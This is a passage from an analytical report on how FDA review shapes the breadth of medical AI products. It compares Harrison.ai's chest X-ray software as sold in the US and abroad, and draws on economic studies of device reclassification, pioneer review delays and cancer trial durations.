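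If anticipating FDA review steers developers, it steers them toward tasks with large archives of labeled cases. Such tasks are verifiable in a limited sense, because an outsider could repeat the accuracy test but would learn little from it about whether using the product makes anyone healthier.

### From a narrow list to a steering effect

The list makes products look narrower than they are. Aidoc has 35 entries but only six product names, because most of the entries are successive clearances of its triage software for different findings. A hospital might see one growing product where someone counting entries would see dozens of small tools. The small model of breadth predicts this pattern when a developer splits a broad product into several applications. This pattern is decent evidence that the rules shape what companies include in each submission, but much weaker evidence that they shape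 what companies build.

The list also shows many similar applications following a first clearance, as theory predicts. Of the 19 De Novo grants made before 2023, 16 had already led to 510(k) clearances under the same product code. The grant that led to the most clearances created the triage category in 2018, for software that alerts stroke teams to a blocked artery in the brain. The FDA has since cleared 85 more submissions under that code, from 27 companies.

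The pattern suggests imitation, but the product code records only that a device does triage. It doesn't show whether later firms also copied the first firm's indication and study design. Some of the 85 clearances were repeats for the same company, so there were far fewer imitators than clearances.

Another argument for steering is that the growing supply of predicates could well have kept developers in radiology, though it is less likely to explain why they went there to begin with. Radiology has the most AI devices to compare a new one with, and its developers rarely need the harder routes. Alshahrani finds the availability of predicates a plausible explanation for the difference in routes. But the first radiology device on the list, authorized in 1998, detected suspicious areas on mammograms, and the FDA kept that kind of software in its highest risk class until 2020. Developers evidently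 found radiology attractive before it offered them an easy route.

### Other reasons for narrow products

Radiology had plentiful digital images decades before most specialties had comparable data, because hospitals and manufacturers adopted a common format for medical scans in the 1980s and 1990s. If that early supply of data explains where developers use AI, AI should be far more common in radiology software than in other medical software that faces the same review. In Stern's data, AI appeared in 283 of 3,729 radiology software devices (7.6%) and in 20 of 4,948 software devices from seven other specialties (0.4%). The general burden of the 510(k) route cannot explain this nineteen-fold difference, because all of the devices came from the same FDA database of moderate-risk clearances.

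If radiology leads the FDA's list because it works with images, it should also lead under other regulators. It does in Australia, where it makes up 60.8% of the 125 entries on that country's list. However, Rowe and colleagues matched 71 of those entries to products on the FDA's list, so the Australian list is only partly independent evidence. Pathology fits the image explanation less well. Its slides are also images, and many departments have now digitized them, but it has only ten entries on the FDA's list, six of which needed De Novo or premarket approval. Late digitization and the harder regulatory route could each explain the low number, but ten entries are too few to tell which does.

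Developers may also prefer tasks with agreed answers. Experts can mostly agree on the outline of a kidney, and a biopsy can settle whether a lump was cancer, but no scan or biopsy can confirm most psychiatric diagnoses. This preference could come from the FDA, which wants a standard of truth to compare software with, or from developers' own need for the same answers to train and test their models. The FDA's list includes only authorized devices, so telling these explanations apart requires looking at AI that no regulator reviews, such as research prototypes. The same tasks should dominate there if developers' own need is the cause, whereas developers should turn to less settled questions if the cause is the FDA.

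What hospitals buy probably matters as well. Golshani and Joseph mention the established commercial channels for getting image software into radiology departments, and companies that sell scanners already have those channels. If this affects what companies build, product choices should differ between kinds of company, and Lee and Youn found that they do. Radiology made up 93.0% of authorizations for large established companies, 71.8% for start-ups and 23.1% for technology companies, though the last figure comes from only 13 authorizations. Lee and Youn classified many of the smaller firms by founding year and name, so there will be some errors, but the gap between established companies and start-ups is large. The FDA's rules do not explain the gap, because they are the same for every company. Experience with the FDA is also an unlikely explanation, because experienced companies should be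 better placed to take on unfamiliar specialties, yet they do so less.

This evidence is about specialty, however, and doesn't show whether hospitals prefer narrow tools. If purchasing keeps products narrow, hospitals should keep buying single-purpose software even when a cleared, broad alternative costs about the same. If FDA review keeps them narrow, the broad product should sell well once it is available.

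Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not there is evidence that patients benefit, and that investors value young companies more for clearance than for clinical results. They base this on earlier work and did not measure it themselves. If they are right, payment strengthens the effect of the FDA's requirements, since developers earn little more from evidence beyond what clearance requires. If payment is also a separate cause, developers should add a finding to a device when an insurer begins to pay for it, even if the review rules stay the same. Under steering, they would add it when the evidence requirements changed, even if the payment did not.

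Finally, older models may have been unable to do more. A network trained to find one kind of lesion could not draft a report on the whole scan, even if the regulator would have allowed it. Nearly 40% of the entries date from before 2023, and development of many later ones must have begun by then. If this explanation is right, products should broaden as models improve, even if the rules stay the same.

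General models have since improved a great deal, so the explanation should weaken as new products arrive. This is hard to test now because the rules for such models are unsettled. In August 2026 the FDA was still asking for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. If broad products remain scarce, the cause could be uncertainty about review or just the years it takes to develop a medical product. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models. Researchers could use those tags to check whether products built on broad models also get broader clearances.

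### What the list leaves out

The list includes only devices the FDA authorized, which creates a selection problem. Suppose it held 40 narrow products and 5 broad ones (the numbers are invented). Developers might have started 50 of each and abandoned most of the broad ones when FDA reviews went badly. They might have expected bad reviews and started only five broad projects. Or they might have started only five because hospitals wanted narrow tools, and would have done the same without a regulator. The list would be identical in all three cases, but regulatory anticipation determined what developers built only in the second.

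The list's most serious gap is that it omits abandoned projects, which would give the clearest evidence that anticipated regulation steers what developers build. A company that drops a broad product after an early conversation with its lawyers leaves no public record at the FDA.

The list's omissions can also make medical AI look narrower and more uniform than it is. The list excludes tools that fall outside device review, such as some software that advises doctors and lets them check the reasoning. It also excludes low-risk devices that need no application, because the agency compiles the list from its decisions on applications. Rowe and colleagues found that 98.8% of the American entries were in Class II and none were in Class I. Australia's list includes low-risk devices that manufacturers classify themselves. There, 18.4% of entries were in Class I, and 8.0% were administrative and workflow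 tools, compared with 1.1% in the United States. The two countries classify software differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But they weaken Kim's suggestion that developers concentrate on Class II devices to avoid premarket approval, since Class II's share is high partly because the American list omits Class I devices.

Functions that a company removed before clearance are missing too. The list gives only each device's decision date, submission number, name, company, review panel and product code. The FDA also publishes summaries, but Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that these omit most of what applicants submit, so a function that a company withdrew under questioning may not appear in any public record.

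## The same radiology software under different regulators

A company may still sell functions in other countries that it leaves out of its FDA application, and outsiders can count them there. The best-documented example comes from Harrison.ai, the Australian company that asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from review. It used to sell its chest X-ray software as Annalise. The company announced in *Annalise CXR is CE marked for use in the UK and Europe* that the software could detect 124 findings and would highlight them on the image for a radiologist to check. A CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets European requirements. An independent body must first check the evidence for all but the lowest-risk medical devices.

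The American version did much less. At its launch on November 1, 2023, it offered alerts for five chest X-ray findings and seven head CT findings. The launch announcement, *The most comprehensive radiology triage suite for chest X-rays and head CTs*, still called it the most comprehensive triage tool of its kind in the country, so by the company's own account its American rivals offered even less. The head CT software had a similar gap. Medical Device Network's *Two FDA wins for Annalise.ai's hydrocephalus triage tool* gave the company's figure of up to 130 findings for the whole platform, when the FDA had cleared five of the company's CT algorithms.

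### Nine clearances for thirteen findings

The company reached its American total in small steps. Its first clearance came in February 2022, after a test on 949 X-rays, according to Innolitics, which republishes FDA records. That clearance covered collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and the more dangerous form in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest. Two more chest X-ray clearances followed on the same day in March 2023. One took 249 days, according to Innolitics, and the other, which covered only spinal fractures, took 243.

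The company handled head CT in much the same way. It covered four types of bleeding in one FDA application (summarized in FDA, 2023) but filed a separate one for a blockage of fluid in the brain.

| FDA decision | Findings added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| February 24, 2022 | Pneumothorax, tension pneumothorax | 2 |
| March 28, 2023 | Fluid around the lungs, free gas in the abdomen | 4 |
| March 28, 2023 | Compression fracture of the spine | 5 |
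| April 3, 2023 | Four types of bleeding in or around the brain | 9 |
| August 15, 2023 | Obstructive hydrocephalus (blocked fluid in the brain) | 10 |
| September 22, 2023 (two clearances) | Displaced brain tissue, brain swelling | 12 |
| April 23, 2025 | None | 12 |
| March 3, 2026 | Acute infarct (stroke damage from a lost blood supply) | 13 |

The company announced the 2026 total in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Clearance for Acute Infarct Triage on Non-Contrast CT Brain* (2026).

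The April 2025 clearance added no new findings but combined the five previously cleared chest X-ray findings in one device. Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise* reproduces the FDA's summary, which shows that the company reused the test images from its three earlier applications, 3,252 X-rays from four American hospital networks. Because the company could later sell the findings as one product on largely the same evidence, the original split into three clearances probably reflected how it gathered and submitted evidence more than any limit in the software.

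Gathering that evidence takes a lot of expert time. At least two American board-certified radiologists had to judge each X-ray, with a third to settle disagreements. Each of the five findings needed about 650 X-rays on average. At that rate, 124 findings would need about 80,000 X-rays and 160,000 expert readings. This estimate is rough because one X-ray can help test several findings, and X-rays showing rare findings could be much harder to collect. A company would still have to do most of this work even if the FDA reviewed its application immediately.

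The chest X-ray software did well on the test by a common measure of accuracy, the chance that software gives a higher score to a random scan with the finding than to a random scan without it. That chance was between 97.2% and 98.9%, depending on the finding.

The 2023 application for brain bleeding also shows the kind of imitation we would expect if developers anticipate regulation. Harrison.ai chose Infervision's triage software as its predicate. According to the FDA's summary, the two products' indications differ only in the conditions they cover. Harrison.ai's platform could reportedly do far more, yet the company described its product in nearly the same terms as Infervision's. However, the 510(k) route depends on such resemblance, so some copying would appear whatever the company wanted to build.

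### What the American version may not do

Harrison.ai's American software can alert a hospital that a chest X-ray study may show a collapsed lung, but the alert applies to the whole study and is not allowed to show the doctor where the problem is. Doctors may not base a decision on the alert alone or use it to rule out a finding. The software can move a scan up the queue but not down, and it is cleared only for patients aged 22 or older.

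The company chose the triage category, which bars software from pointing to part of the image but does not require a study of doctors. The company measured the accuracy of the software alone, then timed it on 303 scans with urgent findings. Alerts took 42 seconds on average.

Triage also restricts which findings a product can include, because many things a radiologist notes on a chest X-ray, such as a long-healed rib fracture, are not urgent, and more accuracy data would not change that. The company did include spinal fractures in the category by sending those alerts to clinicians in bone-health and fracture-prevention programs. Even so, the choice of category must explain some of the gap between 124 findings and five, regardless of what the FDA would have required for each finding.

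DeepHealth chose differently for its Chest XRay, the other product here sold in both markets. The FDA cleared it as detection software, and Imaging Technology News reports that it can detect abnormalities and locate them on the image. An American product can therefore mark a finding on the image if its maker provides evidence for that claim.

DeepHealth's clearance also shows how much the number of findings depends on what a company counts as one. One of its four categories is abnormalities of the pleural space, the area around the lungs. For the same area, Harrison.ai lists fluid, a collapsed lung and a collapsed lung under pressure as three separate findings. Harrison.ai's five findings may therefore cover less of the chest than DeepHealth's four. Without a comparable list for DeepHealth's European version, we can't tell how much narrower the American version is.

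### The petition and the denial

Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to exempt certain devices. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes the company's complaint that American policies are "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI." In exchange for the exemption, firms would monitor their products after sale, disclose more about them and train users.

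According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025), a firm could use the exemption for a new triage product only if it already had a triage clearance. For detection or diagnosis software, it would need an earlier clearance for detection, diagnosis or both. Harrison.ai's American clearances have been for triage, so the exemption would have let it add urgent findings, but its first American product that marks the image would still have needed an ordinary review. The petition alone would therefore not have brought the full European version to the United States.

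The FDA had to answer within 180 days, or the law would have treated the petition as granted. In deciding whether a type of device still needs review, the agency considers whether users would notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would, because they look at the same images as the software. The FDA replied on April 1, 2026 that the patient's true condition often isn't known when the doctor reads the scan, so a wrong output could cause a misdiagnosis before anyone recognized the error.

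According to Carey, the FDA also objected that manufacturers would have judged for themselves whether their monitoring plans matched the risk, with no way for the agency to evaluate each plan. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the agency cited variable performance and the limits of monitoring after sale. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the agency also argued it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

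The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) opposed the petition. RSNA (2026) warned that radiology AI can miss a finding or delay a diagnosis without visibly malfunctioning. It argued that success with mammograms is little evidence of success with lung nodules, and that monitoring after sale is too undeveloped to replace review before sale.

The American College of Radiology asked for many more conditions, though it did not reject the idea outright. It worried that firms might seek an easy clearance just to get the exemption for something more complex. It also objected that hospitals would have to do more checking without being paid for it. Under its proposal, clearance for a narrow tool would not exempt a product built on a foundation model unless that product did a similarly narrow task. A firm could then use a general model without losing the exemption, but it would have a reason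 to keep its product narrow.

Carey reports that most of the more than 45 comments on the petition opposed it. But the consultancy Innolitics (2026) tallied 20 comments and counted six in favor, six against and eight that supported it with conditions.

Both sides supported one possible reform. The American College of Radiology suggested that, for products only qualified doctors may use, the FDA could rely on tests of the software alone instead of studies of whether doctors read images better with it. Harrison.ai backed a similar proposal in its reply to the denial, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. The reform could affect what companies build more than the exemption would have, because they would no longer need much of the extra evidence that makes a detection claim harder to support than a triage claim. But those studies are also the best evidence that a detection tool helps the doctor who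 uses it.

### Applications on hold and findings that disappear

Published accounts differ on which 510(k) applications the FDA counted in its figure for radiology software put on hold. Carey says the figure covers all the 510(k)s that the FDA *cleared* under one product code. Harrison.ai says it covers all the 510(k)s that companies *filed* under that code, and that performance testing was the problem in most cases but not necessarily all.

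If Carey is right, every hold in the figure ended in a clearance, so the figure is evidence of delay, but if Harrison.ai is right, some of the applications may have failed. Either way, the figure doesn't show how many findings companies gave up to get clearance.

The National Institutes of Health's *Additional Information Requests* (2024) explains that the FDA puts an application on hold and formally requests more information if it finds at least one major deficiency, such as missing tests, unclear methods or labeling claims that the evidence does not support. A company can respond to an unsupported claim by providing more evidence or by deleting the claim, which makes the product narrower.

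The FDA thinks the holds show that experience with one product doesn't guarantee good evidence for the next, while Harrison.ai thinks they show a problem with the evidence the agency expects. The figure is consistent with both views, but if experienced firms keep failing to supply what the FDA wants, the agency probably hasn't made its expectations clear enough. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, developers give up earlier when they expect an approver to keep asking for more.

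Harrison.ai argues that companies respond by removing findings from their products or narrowing the uses they claim. According to Harrison.ai, the FDA tracks withdrawn applications and negative decisions but does not systematically track these reductions. The company calls these reductions "invisible self-censorship" and concedes that they may sometimes be appropriate.

The company would benefit commercially from looser rules, and it has no figures for the practice. The claim is still plausible, because deleting a finding is often cheaper than running another study. The FDA could check it fairly easily by comparing the findings in each original application with those in the final clearance, and could publish totals without naming companies or products. If reviewers mostly remove findings that the software detects badly, the narrowing protects patients. The case for changing the evidence requirements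 would be stronger if companies mostly drop findings that have good results but too few test cases.

Such a count would still leave out the findings that companies never submitted because they expected trouble. Comparing a company's products with those it sells abroad may be the best way to identify them.

### Approval for changes in advance

The FDA suggested that firms could get some of what Harrison.ai wanted through predetermined change control plans. In these plans, a company describes the changes it expects to make to its software and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain its software on images from a new scanner, and promise to release the update only if it does at least as well as the old version on a fixed set of test scans.

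These plans let a firm update a product without repeating the whole review for each improvement. They are less useful for broadening a narrow product. Harrison.ai objects that the evidence requirements for software that covers many findings would stay the same. A company must also know in advance what it wants to change and what test the FDA will accept, which may be difficult with a foundation model whose useful abilities become clear only later. The FDA's record for one of Harrison.ai's head CT clearances in September 2023 shows no authorized plan.

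RSNA sees the plans mainly as a safeguard. It wants the FDA to make them mandatory and to let hospitals, as well as manufacturers, report directly to the agency when software doesn't perform as expected. Developers would have more to prepare before applying, but the FDA would have better grounds for trusting later changes.

### Aidoc's fourteen conditions

Aidoc's clearance in January 2026 suggests that American review doesn't limit software to a handful of findings. The company's triage software looks for 14 urgent conditions on abdominal CT scans, including appendicitis, blocked bowels, tears in the aorta and injuries to the liver, spleen and kidneys. Eleven were new and three already had clearance. The software uses one foundation model for all 14. The same regulator had cleared Harrison.ai's software, which is in the same category, for five findings on chest X-rays.

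Aidoc's *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* reports a study at several sites in which the software flagged an average of 97% of scans with a given condition and correctly ignored 98% of scans without it. Aidoc also reports about a tenth as many false alerts as with its older tools, which each looked for a single condition.

The low rate of false alerts makes this breadth practical. Suppose the software has a 2% chance of a false alert for each condition, and its errors are independent. A scan with none of the 14 conditions would then have about a 25% chance of triggering at least one false alert. At 10% per condition, the chance would be 77%. With 124 findings, even the 2% rate would produce a false alert on 92% of such scans. The real numbers would be lower because errors in one model probably overlap, but a triage tool that flags most of the queue is useless under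 any regulator. A detection tool that marks findings while a doctor reads the scan can still be useful with more errors, though these also take up the doctor's time.

False alerts are another problem when a condition is rare. If one scan in 100 shows the condition, software with Aidoc's average accuracy would raise about two false alerts for every true one. That may be acceptable for catching a torn aorta, but it probably isn't for a minor finding.

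Aidoc's clearance covers many conditions, but only in one part of the body, and like Harrison.ai's, it is limited to triage. Aidoc's planned chest findings and its report-drafting software remained investigational. The company also had much more experience with FDA review than most firms, so its success doesn't show that a start-up could have gotten the same product cleared.

### What the two markets can reveal

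The Annalise comparison is much more useful than the FDA's list of devices because the broad product exists. Harrison.ai built software for 124 findings, so technical limits don't explain its narrower American offer. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, an opinion piece by Dreyer and Hillis of Massachusetts General Hospital, treats the software as one algorithm that can identify 124 findings abroad and has permission for five in the United States. Dreyer and Hillis disclose that they know the company through board service and joint research. The versions and launch dates may have differed between markets, so the comparison holds the model only roughly constant.

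This is good evidence that the American rules affected what Harrison.ai sold, but it is also evidence that they did not stop the company from building a general product. Harrison.ai could earn money from the other findings in Australia, Europe and elsewhere. A company that depended entirely on American sales might never have trained its model on those findings. The comparison cannot show what such a company would have done, because there would be no broader foreign version to compare with the American one.

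The markets also differ in ways other than regulation. The company designed its first American product for triage and boasted of reaching 12 cleared findings in under two years, so speed seems to have mattered to it. It has since qualified for extra Medicare payments for hospitals that use certain new technologies. Such payments could lead a company to seek clearance for a few valuable emergency findings first, even if the FDA would have accepted a longer list. The American market is also large enough to justify a separate product, whereas a company might enter a smaller market only if it could sell its existing version there.

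A longer list abroad also doesn't prove that the American list is too short. Dreyer and Hillis cite one review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States, and another in which the FDA had authorized just one of 26 pathology tools sold in Europe and Britain. These large differences in availability don't show how often doctors use the missing tools or whether patients do better with them. Grennan and Town found that the many stents missing from the American market accounted for a fairly small share of use in Europe. The same could be true of the 119 X-ray findings that Harrison.ai does not offer Americans. Data on how often doctors act on each finding would help settle the question.

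Harrison.ai reports no serious incidents in more than 16 million imaging studies across over 20 countries, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). This is reassuring about obvious failures but much less so about the silent failures that worry RSNA, since a doctor who misses the same tumor as the software may not know there is anything to report. Trials comparing patients at hospitals that use the full version with patients at hospitals that get only the urgent findings would be a much better test of whether the extra functions help.

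The company is now seeking permission for a much broader product in the United States. In November 2026 it announced that the FDA had given Breakthrough Device Designation to its software that drafts radiology reports from the current scan, earlier scans and the patient's history. In a small pilot study, the drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal test covering 14 types of urgent finding, they included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. The software does not yet have clearance, and the FDA is still working out how to evaluate generative AI in medical devices. If the software reaches the market, the number of findings it is allowed to report, and the number the company removes before then, would be a better test of American review than the five chest X-ray alerts the company sells there today.

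## What happened to innovation when approval rules changed

When a company sells different products in two countries, differences between the countries' hospitals and insurers may be part of the reason. Studying a change in one country's rules avoids much of this problem, because the buyers stay roughly the same while the regulator's requirements change. If the FDA starts to require less evidence for one type of device and developers then invent more devices of that type, the old requirement had probably been holding them back, which a list of authorized products could not show.

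Inventors might have turned to the device at that moment anyway, so economists use a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in the affected group with the change over the same years in a similar group that the rule didn't affect. In 1994, for example, the FDA announced that it would move soft contact lenses for daily wear from Class III to Class II but keep extended-wear lenses in Class III. Suppose patents for daily-wear lenses then rose from 10 a year to 30, while patents for extended-wear lenses rose from 10 to 15 (these numbers are invented). Daily-wear lenses gained 20 patents a year but would probably have gained 5 without the change, so the estimated effect is 15 patents a year. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together in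 the years before the rule changed.

### From Class III to Class II

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) applied this method to FDA reclassifications from 1980 to 2015. The main sample of moves from Class III to Class II has 12 device types, including contact lenses, spinal fusion devices and digital mammography machines, all of which the FDA moved on its own initiative. Their makers could then use the 510(k) route instead of premarket approval, which device firms estimated would cost them about a third as much.

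Rogers used three comparison groups. The matched group consists of device types that the FDA never reclassified but that had similar numbers of patents, submissions and new firms beforehand. The similar-use group consists of device types, such as extended-wear lenses, that treat the same kinds of ailment as the reclassified devices at comparable risk. The later group consists of device types that the FDA reclassified in the same way only after the study period. Rogers prefers the matched group because patenting tends to grow over time, so the groups being compared should start at about the same level.

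| Per device type, per year | Average before | Change against matched group | Against similar-use group | Against later group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Class III to II** | | | | |
| Patents | 8.25 | +11.6 | +24.9 | +23.5 |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| First-time firms submitting | 0.07 | +0.42 | +0.45 | +0.44 |
| Reported hospitalizations | 0.25 | +3.0 | +3.1* | +2.9* |
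| **Class II to I** | | | | |
| Patents | 16.5 | +10.4* | +32.3 | +34.8 |
| New firms patenting | 7.45 | +5.4 | +11.7 | +12.7 |
| Reported hospitalizations | 0.14 | −1.8 | −1.1 | −3.4* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Rogers's main estimates, which come from the matched group, are a 140 percent rise in patents and a 315 percent rise in submissions. These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small, and they have changed between versions of the study. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), Rogers's summary of an earlier version, gave increases of up to 400 percent. With only 12 device types, the finding that innovation rose a lot is more trustworthy than any particular figure.

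Patents and submissions rose at different speeds. Submissions jumped as soon as the new class took effect, too soon for firms to have invented the devices in response. Rogers suggests that some firms had products ready but had not thought premarket approval worthwhile, and that others already sold theirs in Europe. Harrison.ai's missing X-ray findings could be a similar case, since the company has already built the software that detects them. Patents rose gradually over several years, as one would expect if firms had started new research.

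The patents matter more for understanding what developers choose to build. A firm usually files for a patent well before it applies to the FDA, so the increase in patents suggests that firms choose research projects partly by the review they expect years later. Some of the extra patents may instead have come about because more products on the market gave inventors more to improve. About a third may also have been for related technologies rather than devices. When Rogers used a language model to screen out patents that did not describe a device, the estimated gain fell from 11.6 patents a year to 7.8. That gain was still larger than the 5 patents a year that passed the same screen before the change.

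Firms with little experience with the FDA responded the most. Submissions rose by about 850 percent among the least experienced quarter of firms and by about 50 percent among the most experienced. Before reclassification, a first-time applicant appeared in a given device type about once every 14 years. Reclassification added roughly one more every two and a half years.

Rogers also sorted the patents by topic and found that the direction of innovation changed as well as the amount. After devices moved to Class II, the largest increases included patents on catheters and other delivery systems and on polymers and coatings, which Rogers connects with less invasive procedures and better materials. Inventors could have shifted this effort from closely related devices, which would make the total increase in innovation smaller. Rogers found no significant decline in patents for those devices, but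 the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of about five patents a year.

The safety results are harder to interpret. Rogers concludes that serious adverse events did not change systematically after moves to Class II, but reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year per device type. With an alternative estimation method, that rise was significant against all three comparison groups. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, described the safety results in an earlier version as having "mixed signs, somewhat noisy". Hospitalizations could have risen because more patients were using the devices. Rogers could not adjust for this, because only three of the 12 device types matched procedures in the insurance data, so the results cannot establish whether each use of a device became more or less safe.

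### From Class II to Class I

Moves from Class II to Class I removed the 510(k) requirement for devices such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing. Most of these changes came in 1996 and 1998, when the FDA chose devices largely by their past record of injuries. Patenting rose by about 63 percent relative to the matched group, but the increase was not statistically significant. The result also depended on which patents Rogers counted. Patenting clearly increased among patents that the language model identified as devices, but barely changed among patents officially classified as health technology, excluding drugs.

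More new firms did start patenting, and outpatient procedures that used the devices became roughly 30 percent cheaper. The effect on patents was probably smaller because the 510(k) route was already much less demanding than premarket approval, so removing it saved firms less. Hospital beds may also leave less room for invention than spinal implants do.

Reported hospitalizations and deaths fell relative to the comparison groups. Rogers attributes this mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave firms considerable protection when injured patients sued, and they lost that protection when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved more among big firms, which have more to lose in court because a small firm can go bankrupt rather than pay in full. In 2015 the FDA exempted more than 200 other device types whose makers mostly had no such protection, and Rogers found no significant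 change in safety. Changes in reporting could explain some of the earlier decline, because manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database in 1996, but serious reports from other sources fell too.

### Patents in the year a petition succeeded

The FDA usually announced a move from Class III to Class II about two years before it took effect. Inventors could respond during that time, so Rogers counted patents from the announcement. For the 12 moves in the main sample, patenting did not rise unusually before the announcement, which suggests that few firms saw the change coming.

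A second group of 17 device types moved to Class II after a company or trade association petitioned for it. In this group, patents jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run increase was more than twice as large as in the main sample. Firms rarely get from an idea to a patent application within a few months, so many of these inventions must have been under way already. One explanation is regulatory anticipation. A company that has asked for a lighter rule can begin research long before the FDA announces its answer, hoping the petition will succeed.

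But the invention may also have come before the petition. A company is more likely to petition for a cheaper way to sell a device when it has a promising new design. Or a scientific advance could have prompted both the research and the petition. Rogers left the petitioned cases out of the main analysis because of this kind of bias.

Patent records could help separate these explanations. If petitioning companies filed most of the extra patents, they may have petitioned because they already had the inventions. If rivals filed them soon after the announcement, they were more likely responding to the news. Companies whose petitions the FDA refused would be a useful comparison, because they also expected to benefit from a change but didn't get it. Without such evidence, anticipation is only one possible explanation for the jump.

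### The first device and its followers

Reclassification makes review easier for every maker of a device type, but Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied a burden that falls only on the first maker. Pioneer devices spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than the devices that followed them. Stern estimates that a delay this long costs more than 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market.

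*Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014), an earlier version of the work, covers 847 high-risk devices whose makers applied for premarket approval between 1977 and 2007. Stern found little evidence that the delay occurred because reviewers needed time to understand a new technology. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. It later gave some redesigned defibrillators a new product code, and the first device under each new code still took longer to approve, even though reviewers knew the technology well. Across several kinds of heart device, being first under a product code added five to seven months, and being the first of its kind technologically made no significant further difference.

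The delay seems to come from uncertainty about what an application should contain. After the FDA published guidance on how it would evaluate certain heart devices, approvals took about 40 percent less time. This estimate draws on only 15 devices that came after the guidance. The FDA also wrote the guidance after it had approved several products of each type, so reviewers' growing experience could explain part of the improvement. The result still supports the theoretical prediction that clear requirements can help developers even when the requirements are no easier to meet.

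Small firms have the most to gain from such clarity. Stern found that the share of heart-device makers that were financially constrained was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on the definition. A large company can pay its staff through seven months of extra review more easily than a start-up can. Consistent with this, Rogers found that inexperienced firms responded most to lighter rules.

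A firm that waits for someone else to go first can avoid the delay, but it gives up the chance to have the market to itself. Pioneers in Stern's data had that advantage for an average of 3.8 years, which for many firms would be worth much more than avoiding a seven-month delay. The delay makes imitation more attractive, but not the best choice for every firm.

Because the delay depends on the product code, a developer may be able to avoid it by fitting a new technology into an old category. Harrison.ai did something similar when it described its software for brain bleeds in nearly the same terms as Infervision's. This would be harder with a product that drafts whole reports, which has no obvious category. Stern's data include only high-risk devices that won approval, so the exact length of the delay doesn't apply to most medical AI, which goes through the lighter 510(k) route.

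### Drugs that companies can test sooner

The best evidence that approval requirements affect the direction of research comes from cancer drugs. A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, which takes less time when the patients would otherwise die soon. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials. A private company paid for a trial of a treatment for advanced cancer, which followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, paid for a trial of a treatment for early cancer, which followed patients for 9.1 years and took 18 years in all.

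The same pattern appears in trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10 percent of whom survive for five years. About 6,000 were open to patients with localized cancer, about 70 percent of whom survive that long. More than 17,000 trials were for recurrent cancers, which have very poor prospects, while only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

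The evidence suggests that long trials discouraged research into early cancers more than a shortage of good ideas did. Budish and colleagues tested this by looking at some types of cancer for which companies can use a surrogate endpoint instead of survival. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a regulator accepts in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as lower blood pressure instead of fewer strokes. With a surrogate endpoint, a trial need not take longer just because the patients live longer. Among these cancers, those with longer survival did not get less research.

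Budish and colleagues also found that private and public funders both favored quicker trials, which is reasonable to some extent because patients benefit from getting a treatment earlier. But the preference was significantly stronger among private funders. The FDA had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and all six approvals relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

Companies may avoid long trials because their managers want early returns or because a patent's fixed term keeps running during the trial. The study does not establish which matters more. It estimates that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer delays. This figure depends on how much research would have moved to other cancers if companies could have tested drugs for them sooner. The evidence is also somewhat weaker because the main test compares different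 cancers rather than the same cancer before and after a rule change, and the cancers with accepted surrogates could have attracted research for other reasons.

In medical AI, accuracy on stored scans serves much the same purpose as a surrogate endpoint. If developers respond to quick tests as drug companies do, a regulator could encourage them to work on a neglected task by accepting a good quick test for it.

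Rules can also redirect investment. The European Union's orphan drug law encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Kim, Chatterjee and Higgins (2019), in *Moving Beyond the Valley of Death*, found that the law made venture capitalists more likely to invest in early-stage firms in the fields it affected most. Investors evidently consider how regulators will treat a product even when the company is years from selling one.

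### French firms just below 50 employees

Many French labor rules start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below this threshold. When demand rose for reasons outside firms' control, those just below the threshold increased their innovation much less than other firms did.

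A firm with 49 employees does not yet have to follow the rules, but a successful invention would probably make it grow past the threshold, and the cost of the rules there makes the invention less valuable. Firms with few ideas may also be more content to stay small, which could explain part of the fall but is a less convincing explanation for the weak response to new demand. The results are good evidence that firms invent less because of rules they expect to face later. They are much weaker evidence about narrow products, because the threshold depends on the number of employees and gives a firm no direct reason to prefer one kind of product over another.

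### How far this carries over to AI

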